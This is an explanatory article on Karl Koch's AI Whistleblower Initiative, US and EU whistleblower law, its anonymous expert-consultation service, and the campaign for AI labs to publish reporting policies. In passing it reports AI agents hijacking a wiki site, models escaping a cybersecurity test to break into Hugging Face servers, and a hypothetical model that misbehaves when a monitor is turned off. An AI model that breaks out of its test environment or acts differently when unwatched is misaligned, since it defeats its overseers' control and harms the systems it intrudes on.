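# Karl Koch and the campaign for whistleblower protections at frontier AI companies

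## Who Karl Koch is and why he says AI insiders need protection

Karl Koch is the founder and managing director of the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin non-profit that supports people who want to raise safety concerns from inside frontier AI companies. These companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. AIWI calls the people it serves insiders. Most are current or former employees, but the term also covers contractors and outside testers with inside knowledge. AIWI helps insiders find advice, presses the companies to publish their whistleblowing rules, and argues for stronger legal protection in the United States and the European Union.

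### From AI safety research to AIWI

Koch came to AI safety as a management student. In late 2016 he did volunteer research for the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed Oxford centre that studied large-scale risks. In CEMS's alumni profile *Karl Koch*, he recalls researching whether anyone had deliberately sped up technology that makes the world safer, relative to technology that creates risk. He then left the field, worked as a management consultant in Hong Kong and founded a software business, which was sold in 2023. He had expected powerful AI to arrive much later than it did, and thought business experience would be useful by then.

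ChatGPT changed Koch's estimate, and in August 2025 he described what followed to the podcast host Nathan Labenz in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. He started in mid-2023 with the problem of arms races, not employee rights. Companies that compete over many rounds might agree to slow down or take more care, but only if each can believe what the others say about their speed and safety. Koch saw two promising ways to make such statements checkable: tracing who uses how much computing power, which other people took up, and whistleblowing.

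OpenAI's board briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, which persuaded Koch to hurry. In early 2024 he and Maximilian Nebl, another former start-up founder, set up the project under the name OAISIS. They spent much of that year interviewing, by Koch's count, 170 governance researchers and some insiders, and launched their first service late in the year. OAISIS became the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) in July 2025. Nebl runs its technology and security, according to the initiative's *About AIWI*, and Whistleblower-Netzwerk e.V., a long-established German support group for whistleblowers, hosts the project.

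AIWI is funded by donations. The clearest public figure is in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), which lists a recommended grant of $251,000 for OAISIS, payable through Whistleblower-Netzwerk. The money for that round came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who finances much AI safety work. Labenz was one of the round's grant evaluators. He also told his listeners that he had donated modest sums to AIWI, helped it raise funds and volunteered for it. The interview is still a good record of Koch's views, but Labenz asked its hard questions as a supporter of AIWI.

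### What counts as whistleblowing

A whistleblower is an insider who reports misconduct or danger so that someone will fix it, usually by going above a manager. They can report it internally, to someone such as a senior manager or the board, or externally, to an authority such as a regulator. They can go further and disclose it publicly, to a journalist or to everyone at once.

Koch complains that people hear "whistleblower" and think of Edward Snowden. Most cases begin more quietly. He cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, showing that more than 70% of the people who came to it had first raised the matter at work. The AI whistleblowers he has talked to often did not see themselves as whistleblowers at that stage. When a manager dismissed a concern, they took it one level up, which felt like an ordinary part of the job. But the manager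 may resent this, and the employee's next performance review may suffer.

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) defines retaliation broadly as any disadvantage at work that follows from a report, including dismissal, a punitive transfer, fewer duties, a withheld promotion or the threat of any of these. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids the employer to retaliate. Whether a report qualifies depends on its subject, who makes it and who receives it, and many people who believe they are doing the right thing don't meet all three conditions.

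Two kinds of contract can limit what AI insiders say. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) requires a person to keep certain information secret, and a non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticising the company. A former researcher who signed a non-disparagement agreement could keep every technical secret and still breach it by telling a reporter that the company is reckless.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

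OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity (company shares or similar rights they had already earned). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million and describes the agreement as lifelong. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the story, and said it was removing some of the more onerous wording from its agreements.

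Koch and his co-authors emphasize that reporters got OpenAI to change its position, while the law offered Kokotajlo little help. They also think AI companies have leverage over employees that employers in older industries rarely had. Employees can't sell shares in a private AI company on a stock exchange, so they often have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets them sell on terms it controls. The company can therefore threaten their savings as well as their jobs.

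In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower protection did not help because it covers illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared broke no law. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

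- to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay;
- to set up an anonymous route to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also created an anonymous hotline for staff and later published its whistleblowing policy.

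The letter's weakness was that it contained almost no facts, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out the same day. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. The agreements the signatories were protesting forbade them to say more, which could explain the lack of detail, but outsiders could not tell whether a signatory was withholding information or had little to report.

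Koch has taken up only part of the letter. He and one of that year's OpenAI whistleblowers developed AIWI's first service, an anonymous consultation with independent experts, which comes close to the independent route the signatories wanted. He has not adopted their last demand, protection for people who go public, in his proposals for the United States. Ganz and Koch note that international best practice includes this protection in grave cases, but they advise against asking American lawmakers for it because it would be unprecedented there.

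### The argument and where it is weakest

Koch first argues that AI insiders see trouble before anyone else can, because AI changes quickly and much of the important work happens before any release. His favourite example is internal deployment, a company's own use of a new model, which outside evaluators cannot observe. Events at OpenAI in 2026 support his claim that insiders know first, although outsiders raised the alarm. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that the company reportedly knew for months that its AI agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and disclosed this only after independent researchers had exposed it.

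He then argues that regulators lack the knowledge to find such problems themselves. Koch asks listeners to imagine a researcher who studies the inner workings of models, is unsure what a finding means, and has to explain it to a state attorney general. In an anonymous AIWI survey that was still running in August 2025, every respondent had little or no confidence that a government would understand or act on a report. But Koch did not say on The Cognitive Revolution how many people had responded, AIWI had spread the survey partly through its own network, and the answers measure trust rather than what regulators can do. The argument also weakens its own conclusion, because a right to warn the authorities is worth little if they cannot understand the warning. Ganz and Koch acknowledge this. They call an agency with the power to act equally important and want it to have technical expertise.

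The gap in the law is the best-supported part of the case. Most US protections for private employees cover reports of specific wrongdoing, and a dangerous model may involve none. Lawyers can sometimes fit a safety concern under an existing law. Koch points out that a company that advertises its safety commitments to investors and then ignores them may have committed securities fraud. He also describes a Google employee who lost their job after raising concerns about research misconduct, and who later had a case largely because some of the emails happened to contain the word "fraud". These possibilities offer little reassurance to an employee who has to decide in advance whether to speak.

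In a more recent example, OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sayidali and colleagues write that it is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and told the government. The example is a little awkward, since breaking into servers is a crime when a person does it. But it illustrates the problem of timing well, because before the break-in the employee could have reported only a risk.

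Employees also face pressure to stay silent. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in March 2026 that sweeping NDAs deter people even when no court would enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put the median Anthropic engineer's pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. Many employees also hold work visas that depend on their employer, so they could lose the right to stay in the country if they are dismissed.

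Koch therefore concludes that insiders need legal protection and channels they can trust. AIWI calls insiders a "backstop", and Koch told Labenz that neither whistleblowers nor individual courage would be enough on their own. Labenz questioned whether disclosure changes anything. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok had publicly called itself Hitler, and the company presented its next model without mentioning it. Labenz asked what secret could be worse. Koch replied that people had already made up their minds about xAI, and that the same behaviour from ChatGPT would have been a bigger story. He thinks the prospect of exposure still deters companies, and that it is better to know than not to know. He also admitted that this view requires some faith in democratic institutions.

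### What the fraud figures can support

Ganz and Koch call whistleblower protections "extremely effective", citing figures that in other industries they surface 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Their source is Katyal's 2018 UCLA Law Review article, *Private accountability in the age of artificial intelligence*. The article is a legal argument about AI rather than a count of fraud cases, so the figures are second-hand. They can also only be shares of detected fraud, because undetected fraud can't be counted.

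Taken at face value, the numbers show how fraud is discovered, but they do not measure how much the protections contribute, because some of those people would have spoken up without them. Measuring that would require comparing reporting before and after a law took effect, or between places with and without one.

The figures are even harder to apply to AI. When someone reports fraud, it has already happened, and an investigator can check the books to see whether the tip was right. A warning that a future model may get out of control concerns something that may never happen. If it does not happen, the warning may have been wrong, or it may have prevented the problem, so no one could calculate a success rate for such warnings.

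Some AI reports do resemble reports of fraud, though. Koch says that one frontier company, which he does not name, had no working system to monitor misuse for three to four weeks after a major release. Someone with access to the logs could check that claim now. The fraud figures lend some support to protecting reports of this kind, but very little to the idea that insiders are good at forecasting catastrophe.

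### When the insider may be wrong

Koch accepts that insiders can misjudge risks. About half the respondents to AIWI's survey had low confidence in their own ability to judge them, and one worried about turning minor issues into major crises. A senior member of a safety team told AIWI that this uncertainty was an extremely high barrier to speaking up, though junior staff often rated it lower. Koch calls crying wolf a real concern, but he also sees a danger that people too afraid of raising a false alarm will miss a true one.

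Koch suggests that insiders check a worry with independent experts before escalating it. They can ask a question without revealing secrets or naming their employer, and it is a good outcome if the experts see no problem. This is a fair reply to the objection that insiders mistake disagreement for danger, at least when the question still makes sense without confidential details. It is a weaker reply to the complaint against the Right to Warn letter, because experts who hear no secrets cannot supply the missing facts, and only an authority entitled to see the evidence could.

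Labenz's own experience shows how an honest insider can get it wrong. In late 2022 he tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. The safety measures he saw were trivial to break, and staff would not answer his questions. He consulted friends in the AI safety community and then went to a board member. OpenAI then removed him from the programme for having talked to outsiders. Weeks later the company launched ChatGPT, a weaker model with better controls, and Labenz realised that things had been less bad than OpenAI's refusal to answer had made them look. His concern was still reasonable given what he knew, and Ganz and Koch want the law to apply that test by considering whether a person of similar expertise in the same position would have shared the concern.

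### Warnings and dismissals in 2026

In early January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that the company gave discrimination against a male colleague as the reason, an allegation Beiermeister calls "absolutely false". OpenAI says her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. Sayidali and colleagues present the dismissal as the continuation of a pattern, but they concede in the same paragraph that almost no one can prove it was retaliation, which weakens their claim. The case does show how hard it is to resolve such disputes from outside, and colleagues who watch one may draw their own conclusions whatever the truth is.

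The two best-known resignations of February 2026 were different because neither revealed a secret. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a public letter that declared the world "in peril" and described constant pressure to set aside what matters most. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and explained in the New York Times that she objected to advertisements in ChatGPT. Sreenivasan (2026), in *Is it Already too Late for the AI Whistleblowers?*, doubted that either was a whistleblower, especially Sharma. By the definitions above, that seems right. Koch's argument concerns people who know something that others do not, whereas an employee who resigns over a policy needs only a free press to say so.

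The firings at OpenAI that autumn fit it better. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers say that Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material, and that the company's handling of the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI has not published what they shared, but some of it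 reportedly concerned the architecture of its infrastructure, which companies have ordinary reasons to keep private.

Greg Casar, a member of Congress, said OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers, but the law probably does not treat those employees as whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal think tank LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, explained that California protects employees who report to the government or within their company, but he knew of no law that covers disclosures to private safety organisations. He thought there probably should not be one, though he reserved judgment on whether OpenAI had acted rightly. His doubt is hard to dismiss, because a company could keep few secrets if employees had a right to give confidential material to any outside group that calls itself a safety organisation. But by Koch's premises, independent researchers are the outsiders most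 likely to understand a technical warning, and the law protects employees only if they take it to an official instead.

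## How AIWI helps insiders who have a concern

AIWI's first service, Third Opinion, lets insiders consult independent researchers without sharing confidential information. It is free and launched on 12 December 2024. It deliberately stops short of whistleblowing. An insider asks a question, gets answers from experts, and doesn't have to act on them. In the launch announcement, OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024), Koch said that without a safe path to an outside opinion, AI researchers are "left wondering if their concerns are warranted".

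### One question, step by step

AIWI's *Third Opinion* illustrates the process with the fictional example of Tom, an employee of Omega AI Labs. Tom notices that Omega does not publish its evals, the tests it runs on its models. He suspects this is inadequate for a company of its size, but he may be overreacting, and he doesn't want outsiders to learn about the practice from him.

Suppose Tom wants to ask AIWI whether his lab should publish its evals. He opens AIWI's form on his own computer through Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. He doesn't give his name or employer. AIWI asks only what type of organisation he works for, so that it can pick experts with no ties to his employer. He has to keep the login details the form gives him and check for a reply himself, because AIWI stores no email address and can't notify him.

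Two days later Tom logs in and finds an offer of an anonymous call. On the call, he and AIWI rework his question so that an expert can answer it in some detail: what should decide whether a lab publishes its evals, when it should keep them private, and what the leading labs have done in public. Tom suggests two researchers to ask, and AIWI adds a third. Before seeing the question, the experts must agree to keep confidential both the question and the fact that it came through Third Opinion. Insiders can also refuse to let AIWI send a question to anyone whose identity they don't know.

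AIWI gathers the answers over three weeks and relays them to Tom, and would do the same with any follow-up questions. Tom then uses the answers to argue for a better policy inside his team. He could also have dropped the matter or asked AIWI to put him in touch with a lawyer. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity and promises never to act on a question without the insider's consent.

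### Where it can fail

Tom's question is easy because experts can discuss publication habits without knowing anything about Omega. Suppose he had instead found that a new model misbehaved whenever engineers switched off a particular internal monitor. An expert could say little more than "it depends" unless Tom mentioned the monitor and the behaviour, but a colleague who saw the question might then know at once who had asked it.

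AIWI tells insiders to make a question as specific as they can, but also to consider whether a knowledgeable colleague could trace it to them. It helps them with the wording, but for some concerns no wording will be both specific enough and hard to trace. Experts can also compare a company's practice only with what other companies have made public, which seriously limits how well they can answer questions about internal deployment.

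An insider's writing style can also identify them, so AIWI suggests rewording the question with an open-source language model that runs on their own machine. A February 2026 press report collected by AIWI supports such caution. According to the report, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories based on leaks with internal messages and documents to identify which employees had had access to the information.

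AIWI does not promise that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right. Experts may also disagree, especially about risks that nobody has measured. If there is time, AIWI can arrange a Delphi round, in which the experts see one another's answers and reconsider their own. This will clear up misunderstandings, but the insider may still get two confident opinions that contradict each other. The choice of experts could also bias the answers, because people who agree to help AIWI probably already worry about AI risk, and the insider has a say in choosing them. AIWI says it wants to prevent false alarms, but it has not published how often its experts tell someone there is nothing to worry about.

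Users also have to trust AIWI itself. Zvi Mowshowitz recommended the service a week after its launch in *AI #95*, part of his weekly newsletter, but saw "obvious trust concerns with a new project like this" and advised readers to check the technology before sharing anything too sensitive. AIWI responds that it runs the form on its own encrypted server in Germany, using GlobaLeaks, open-source software that newsrooms also use for anonymous tips. Koch points out that reports by security experts who have tried to break into the software are public. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer who had spoken out himself, endorsed the project at launch.

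These answers address the software well, but they don't show whether AIWI has set up its own server correctly or whether its staff are discreet. AIWI concedes that it cannot guarantee anyone's anonymity. The rule against confidential details is probably the best protection, since it limits the damage if the other safeguards fail.

AIWI has published no figures on how many people have used Third Opinion or what they did afterwards, so outsiders can judge its design but not its results. A low number of users would not necessarily mean it had failed. On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz guessed that perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand people in the world are in a position to spot critical problems, and that only a few dozen will ever seriously consider raising the alarm.

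### Lawyers, money and privacy

An insider who is still worried after hearing from the experts can tell a lawyer the whole story, because attorney-client privilege generally stops a court from forcing lawyers to reveal what a client told them in confidence. AIWI's *Contact Hub* lists seven support organisations, most of which charge nothing. They include Whistleblower Aid, which represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, and Psst, which stores reports in an encrypted "safe" and matches similar ones so that several people can come forward together.

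Insiders have told Koch they doubt a lawyer would understand their problem. AIWI therefore offers, where the law allows, to introduce Third Opinion's experts to the insider's lawyer, who can consult them under privilege. This is also the best way to handle a question that was too vague, because the experts can now see the details they lacked before.

AIWI itself cannot offer legal privilege. It asks people who want help choosing an organisation to leave out everything about their concern, because the conversation could come out in later legal proceedings. A court could also demand any Third Opinion messages that AIWI has not yet deleted.

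The Contact Hub may be most useful simply as a list of organisations that support whistleblowers. Labenz reported that over 90% of respondents to AIWI's survey could not name one. Insiders outside AIWI's network may know even less.

AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* puts the usual legal fees when an employer retaliates at $20,000 to $200,000 and lists three organisations that may help pay them. LASST runs a fund specifically for AI safety whistleblowers, which covers legal costs in the United States. Psst and The Signals Network can also pay for living expenses, therapy or security. AIWI does not control any of this money, and each organisation can turn a case down.

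AIWI also publishes a digital privacy guide and, in selected cases, supplies specially secured devices. Its basic advice is to avoid work computers and, if possible, connect from a public network the insider doesn't regularly use.

### Six names and sixteen anonymous reports

In March 2026 AIWI published a collection of cases, *AI and Tech Whistleblowers Stories*, to show insiders what speaking up had looked like for others. Daniel Kokotajlo and the Right to Warn signatories make up one of the six named cases. The others are:

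- Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents about harm caused by its products;
- Jack Poulson, who resigned from Google over a censored search engine for China;
- Timnit Gebru, whom Google pushed out after executives blocked her research on the risks of language models;
- Shane Jones, who warned that Microsoft's image generator produced violent and sexualised pictures;
- Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla.

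Afterwards, three of the six founded organisations, and Jones still works at Microsoft. Krupski won two court cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remains unemployed.

AIWI reports that all six cases had an impact on the company, but its choice of cases and its definition of impact both make that result more likely. It searched for known cases, and an insider whose warning went nowhere is much less likely to be known. It also counts increased public scrutiny as impact, and a famous case almost always brings scrutiny. The influence on legislation is uncertain too. In its announcement, AIWI credits Kokotajlo's case with influencing SB 53, California's AI transparency law, but later says the direct link is unknown.

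The announcement also says that the six tried internal channels first. AIWI's own case list shows this for only four of them, and lists Haugen and the Right to Warn group as having used external channels.

The 16 anonymous cases come from press reports published between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI finds several patterns in them, including shrinking safety teams, failures to protect children, and military or government use that outpaced internal oversight. Insiders said that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days, and that xAI's safety organisation had two or three people for most of 2025. OpenAI accounts for six of the cases and xAI for five. The two companies may have behaved worse than their competitors, but they may also have had more employees willing to talk to reporters. AIWI did not ask any of the companies for comment.

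AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* adds that these 16 anonymous disclosures, all from a single year, outnumber the six named cases AIWI had documented across nearly a decade. But AIWI selected its cases from a list of more than 70 and says that more will follow, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether insiders have become more reluctant to give their names. The collection is more useful as a set of examples of what might happen than as data on how likely it is.

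### Why AIWI says to see a lawyer first

Most of the named whistleblowers began by telling their employer, and AIWI urges caution at this step. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI recommends that insiders consult an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern, even within the company. A company's promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding, and if its legal department handles the report, those lawyers have to protect the company, not the person who made it.

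AIWI also cites *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, a 2018 US Supreme Court decision. Paul Somers had reported suspected violations of securities law to senior management, but not to the SEC, before Digital Realty dismissed him. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, forbids retaliation against whistleblowers, and the SEC and most federal courts had believed that this covered people who reported internally. The Supreme Court ruled that the Act protects only those who have reported to the SEC. The law firm Crowell & Moring observed that the ruling encourages employees to go to the SEC before, or instead of, telling their supervisors.

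After the ruling, the older Sarbanes-Oxley Act still protects people who report internally, but it is designed mainly for companies with publicly traded shares. Both laws cover securities violations and related offences, so neither helps someone whose only worry is that a model is dangerous.

AIWI's advice is sound, but hard to follow in time. Many insiders don't yet see themselves as whistleblowers when they first raise a concern, so they may already have made the report that puts them at risk by the time they think of calling a lawyer. Caution can also delay a fix. Many of the insiders Koch has talked to expect the leading companies to fix glaring problems once someone points them out, and in those cases telling a colleague is the quickest remedy.

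### How risky is it to report internally?

Two statistics seem to show that internal reporting is both normal and dangerous, though both are narrower than they sound. Koch's figure of more than 70% suggests that most people who go to the SEC have already spoken up at work. AIWI says internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws.

Koch's figure matches one in the SEC's report for the 2021 fiscal year. According to the law firm Jackson Lewis, about 60% of the people who received SEC awards were insiders, and over 75% of those insiders had either raised the matter internally or known that people in the company were aware of it. The figure therefore leaves out everyone whose tip earned no award and includes some people who may have told nobody at work. Neither Koch nor Constantine Cannon's *SEC Whistleblower Program Reports Stunning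 2021 Results* mentions this second group.

The number also dates from 2021, so it can't show what whistleblowers do now. Another law firm, Cleary Gottlieb, noted that the share of successful insiders who skipped internal reporting had risen that year. The SEC left the figure out of its next annual report, according to the law review article *Going Darker*.

The 90% figure comes from *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Petit and colleagues, which examined 102 published decisions from 2010 to 2018 in retaliation cases under Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley. In 91% of them the employee had reported only internally, in 5% only to the government, and in 4% both. In the 19 cases where the retaliation was ruled illegal, 18 employees had reported only internally and one had done both. Stephen Kohn represents whistleblowers for a living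 and chairs the board of the National Whistleblower Center. The study is therefore not independent of the center's warning against internal channels, which AIWI quotes alongside it.

But suppose both statistics described the same 1,000 insiders, 100 of whom suffered retaliation. Kohn and colleagues' 91% and 4% add up to 95% who had told the company at some point.

| Route | Insiders | Retaliation cases | Risk |
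|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Told the company | 750 | 95 | 12.7% |
| Told only the government | 250 | 5 | 2.0% |

Telling the company would then be about six times as risky as going only to the government. This result is sensitive to the split, and the ratio falls to three with a 90–10 split instead of 95–5.

But the two groups barely overlap. Everyone in the SEC's figure had gone to the SEC, whereas 91% of the employees in the court cases had not gone to the government. The SEC's 75% therefore doesn't show how common internal reporting is among the people who might end up in such a case. If 95% of all corporate whistleblowers tell their employer at some point, they would make up 95% of the retaliation cases even if telling the employer added no risk. Published decisions also leave out people who settled, never sued or never found out why they had lost a promotion.

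Kohn and colleagues nevertheless write that internal reporters face higher rates of retaliation. Showing that would require knowing how many people used each route and how many of them faced retaliation, but they counted only cases that reached a decision. The claim may still be true, since an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about, and the SEC accepts anonymous tips. AIWI's case for seeing a lawyer early doesn't depend on this claim. After *Digital Realty*, an employee with evidence of securities fraud can lose Dodd-Frank's protection by telling the company first and being fired before reporting to the SEC.

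## The campaign to make AI companies publish their whistleblowing policies

A company's whistleblowing policy sets out who may report what, who investigates, and how the company protects the person who reports. In mid-2025 five of the six companies AIWI tracks kept theirs private, so a job applicant or an outside researcher could not judge whether it was safe to report internally. On 30 July 2025 AIWI launched its Publish Your Policies campaign at a National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill. AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) lists the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, Transparency International and the National Whistleblower Center among the campaign's more than 30 backers.

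### Three levels of openness

The campaign rates companies on three levels, which AIWI's *AI Companies* defines roughly as follows:

- Level 0: the company discloses that it has a policy, with a general promise not to retaliate and a contact address.
- Level 1: it publishes the policy itself, in enough detail for outsiders to see whom it protects, how investigations work and how long they take.
- Level 2: it publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and how far staff trust the process.

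AIWI asks every company to reach at least Level 1 and thinks they should all aim for Level 2. At launch, only OpenAI was at Level 1. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral were at Level 0.

The levels measure openness, not quality. A company could reach Level 1 with a bad policy, or Level 2 with figures showing that it punishes whistleblowers. AIWI blurs this a little by including feedback deadlines and a clear statement that staff can enforce their rights in its examples of what belongs in Level 1. But AIWI gave OpenAI a "yes" for Level 1 while reporting that its policy at the time had neither, so in practice Level 1 means that the company has published its policy.

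AIWI gives five reasons for publishing the policies. Insiders may be the only people who see a danger, so the public has an interest in whether they can report it safely. Companies that have tried to silence staff can't expect outsiders to trust their reporting channels without evidence. Employees often don't understand their own company's rules, and public criticism could improve those rules. Companies in other industries, including ASML, Heineken and Tata Steel, already publish their policies. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch firms, 54% also published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

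The precedents show that publication is practical, but there is little evidence that it makes a channel work better. AIWI cites a survey by EQS, which sells whistleblowing software. A third of the companies that had lost money through misconduct said they had uncovered more than 80% of the damage through their whistleblowing channels. AIWI also cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports, which linked more reports to fewer and smaller government fines. Both findings are about having a channel that people use, and neither compares companies that publish their policies with companies that don't.

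### Anthropic publishes one of its policies

In December 2025, Anthropic became the second of the six to publish a policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the document covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. An employee who suspects fraud has to rely on other policies, which Anthropic has not published.

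Employees can report a breach anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool. The report goes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer or, if it concerns that officer, to the company's president. Anthropic also promised to check compliance with the policy through monitoring and through internal and external reviews, which AIWI says no other frontier AI company had publicly done. AIWI could not yet tell how far the policy covers research partners, or on what legal basis Anthropic considers these reports protected.

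Tying protection to the RSP has a drawback, because Anthropic writes the RSP and can change it, as it did in February 2026. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly comparison of AI companies' safety practices, criticised Anthropic for replacing its commitment to pause unilaterally with one that depends on what competitors do. An employee who thinks Anthropic should pause therefore has a weaker commitment to cite. Anthropic also expanded its reporting policy that month, adding channels and a way to ask informally about a possible breach.

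### OpenAI's longer policy

OpenAI published its first whistleblowing policy, three pages long, in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. AIWI assessed the policy against the EU Whistleblowing Directive and Transparency International's best-practice principles. Outside experts contributed to the assessment, including Wim Vandekerckhove, a business ethics professor who convened the work on the international standard for internal whistleblowing systems, and Sonya Smallets, a San Francisco employment lawyer.

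AIWI credited OpenAI with an anonymous channel and an explicit ban on retaliation, but found seven faults. OpenAI's lawyers controlled the process despite their conflict of interest, and AIWI saw no evidence that the board oversaw it. OpenAI didn't commit to telling people what happened to their reports, explain who could learn their identity, or publish any measure of how the system performed. Staff could not tell what would trigger an independent investigation or whether they could enforce the promise not to retaliate.

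On 12 January 2026 OpenAI replaced this document with a 13-page policy. AIWI's preliminary count was that OpenAI had wholly or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical:

- The Compliance team now coordinates reports, which reduces the role of the Legal team.
- AI safety concerns form a separate category with their own review.
- OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. In some types of case it may also check for retaliation 30–45 days after closing the investigation.

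AIWI describes the first two changes as partial fixes. The third is also limited, because the deadlines in OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) apply only to misconduct, which mostly means breaking a law or a company policy. OpenAI sets no deadline for AI safety concerns. Compliance staff discuss these with experts and may pass them to senior leadership or a board committee, but OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. The aim is to determine whether the right people made the decision with enough information, so a dangerous decision could still pass.

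Koch most wants companies to hear about dangers that don't involve breaking a rule, and OpenAI handles these concerns least formally. An employee who reports expenses fraud can expect an update within a month, but a researcher who thinks a new model is unsafe has no set date for one unless someone has also broken the law or intentionally violated a safety policy.

AIWI still considered the new policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's, but listed several gaps. The policy describes no appeal and no direct route to the board's safety committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome. It does not establish that staff could enforce promises that go beyond what the law already guarantees. Only the EU appendix requires consent before OpenAI reveals a whistleblower's identity. The policy also omits some commitments that SB 53 calls for, such as monthly updates. OpenAI may do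 some of these things in practice, but employees can't tell from the text.

### How much the campaign caused

OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the assessment arrived. Without earlier drafts, outsiders can't tell what changed afterwards. The overlap between AIWI's recommendations and the new text is weak evidence that AIWI influenced it, because the EU directive, which already applied to OpenAI, requires deadlines and impartial handling. California had also enacted SB 53 in September 2025, which OpenAI's policy links to.

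Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy less than five months after the campaign began. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Koch particularly welcomed that the company appeared to be acting without direct pressure from regulators or a scandal. But regulation may have played a part, since Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 in the same month. The Future of Life Institute had also been calling for publication. Rivalry may have contributed too. The Information's headline on OpenAI's revision was about OpenAI one-upping Anthropic.

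The campaign probably added to the pressure on two companies that had other reasons to act, and AIWI's detailed criticism may have shaped what OpenAI wrote. The campaign had not persuaded any of the other four companies to publish by June 2026.

### Where the six companies stand

The *AI Safety Index* contains the most recent comparison of all six, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The Institute also scored the quality of each policy from 0 to 10, using 29 items, including anonymous reporting and protection for AI safety concerns.

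| Company | What the public can read | Quality score | Main basis for the score |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on RSP breaches only | 5.7 | Published policy |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 5.6 | Survey answers |
| OpenAI | Full policy | 5.4 | Published policy |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | 4.7 | Harassment policy and survey answers |
| xAI | Brief statement about protections | 1.0 | Survey answers from 2025 |
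| Mistral | Statement that a policy exists | 0.5 | Public statement |

On AIWI's scale, OpenAI is at Level 1, Anthropic partly meets Level 1, and the other four companies remain at Level 0. All six scored zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work. Anthropic may be the closest to Level 2, since it has promised monitoring and once shared some usage information with METR. On its transparency page, updated on 23 July 2026, Anthropic still describes its anonymous channel as one for reporting breaches of the RSP.

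The top three scores are too close to support a ranking. The Institute gave OpenAI zero on whether investigators can exchange messages with an anonymous reporter, although OpenAI's policy provides for this. Full marks on this item would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, level with Google DeepMind's.

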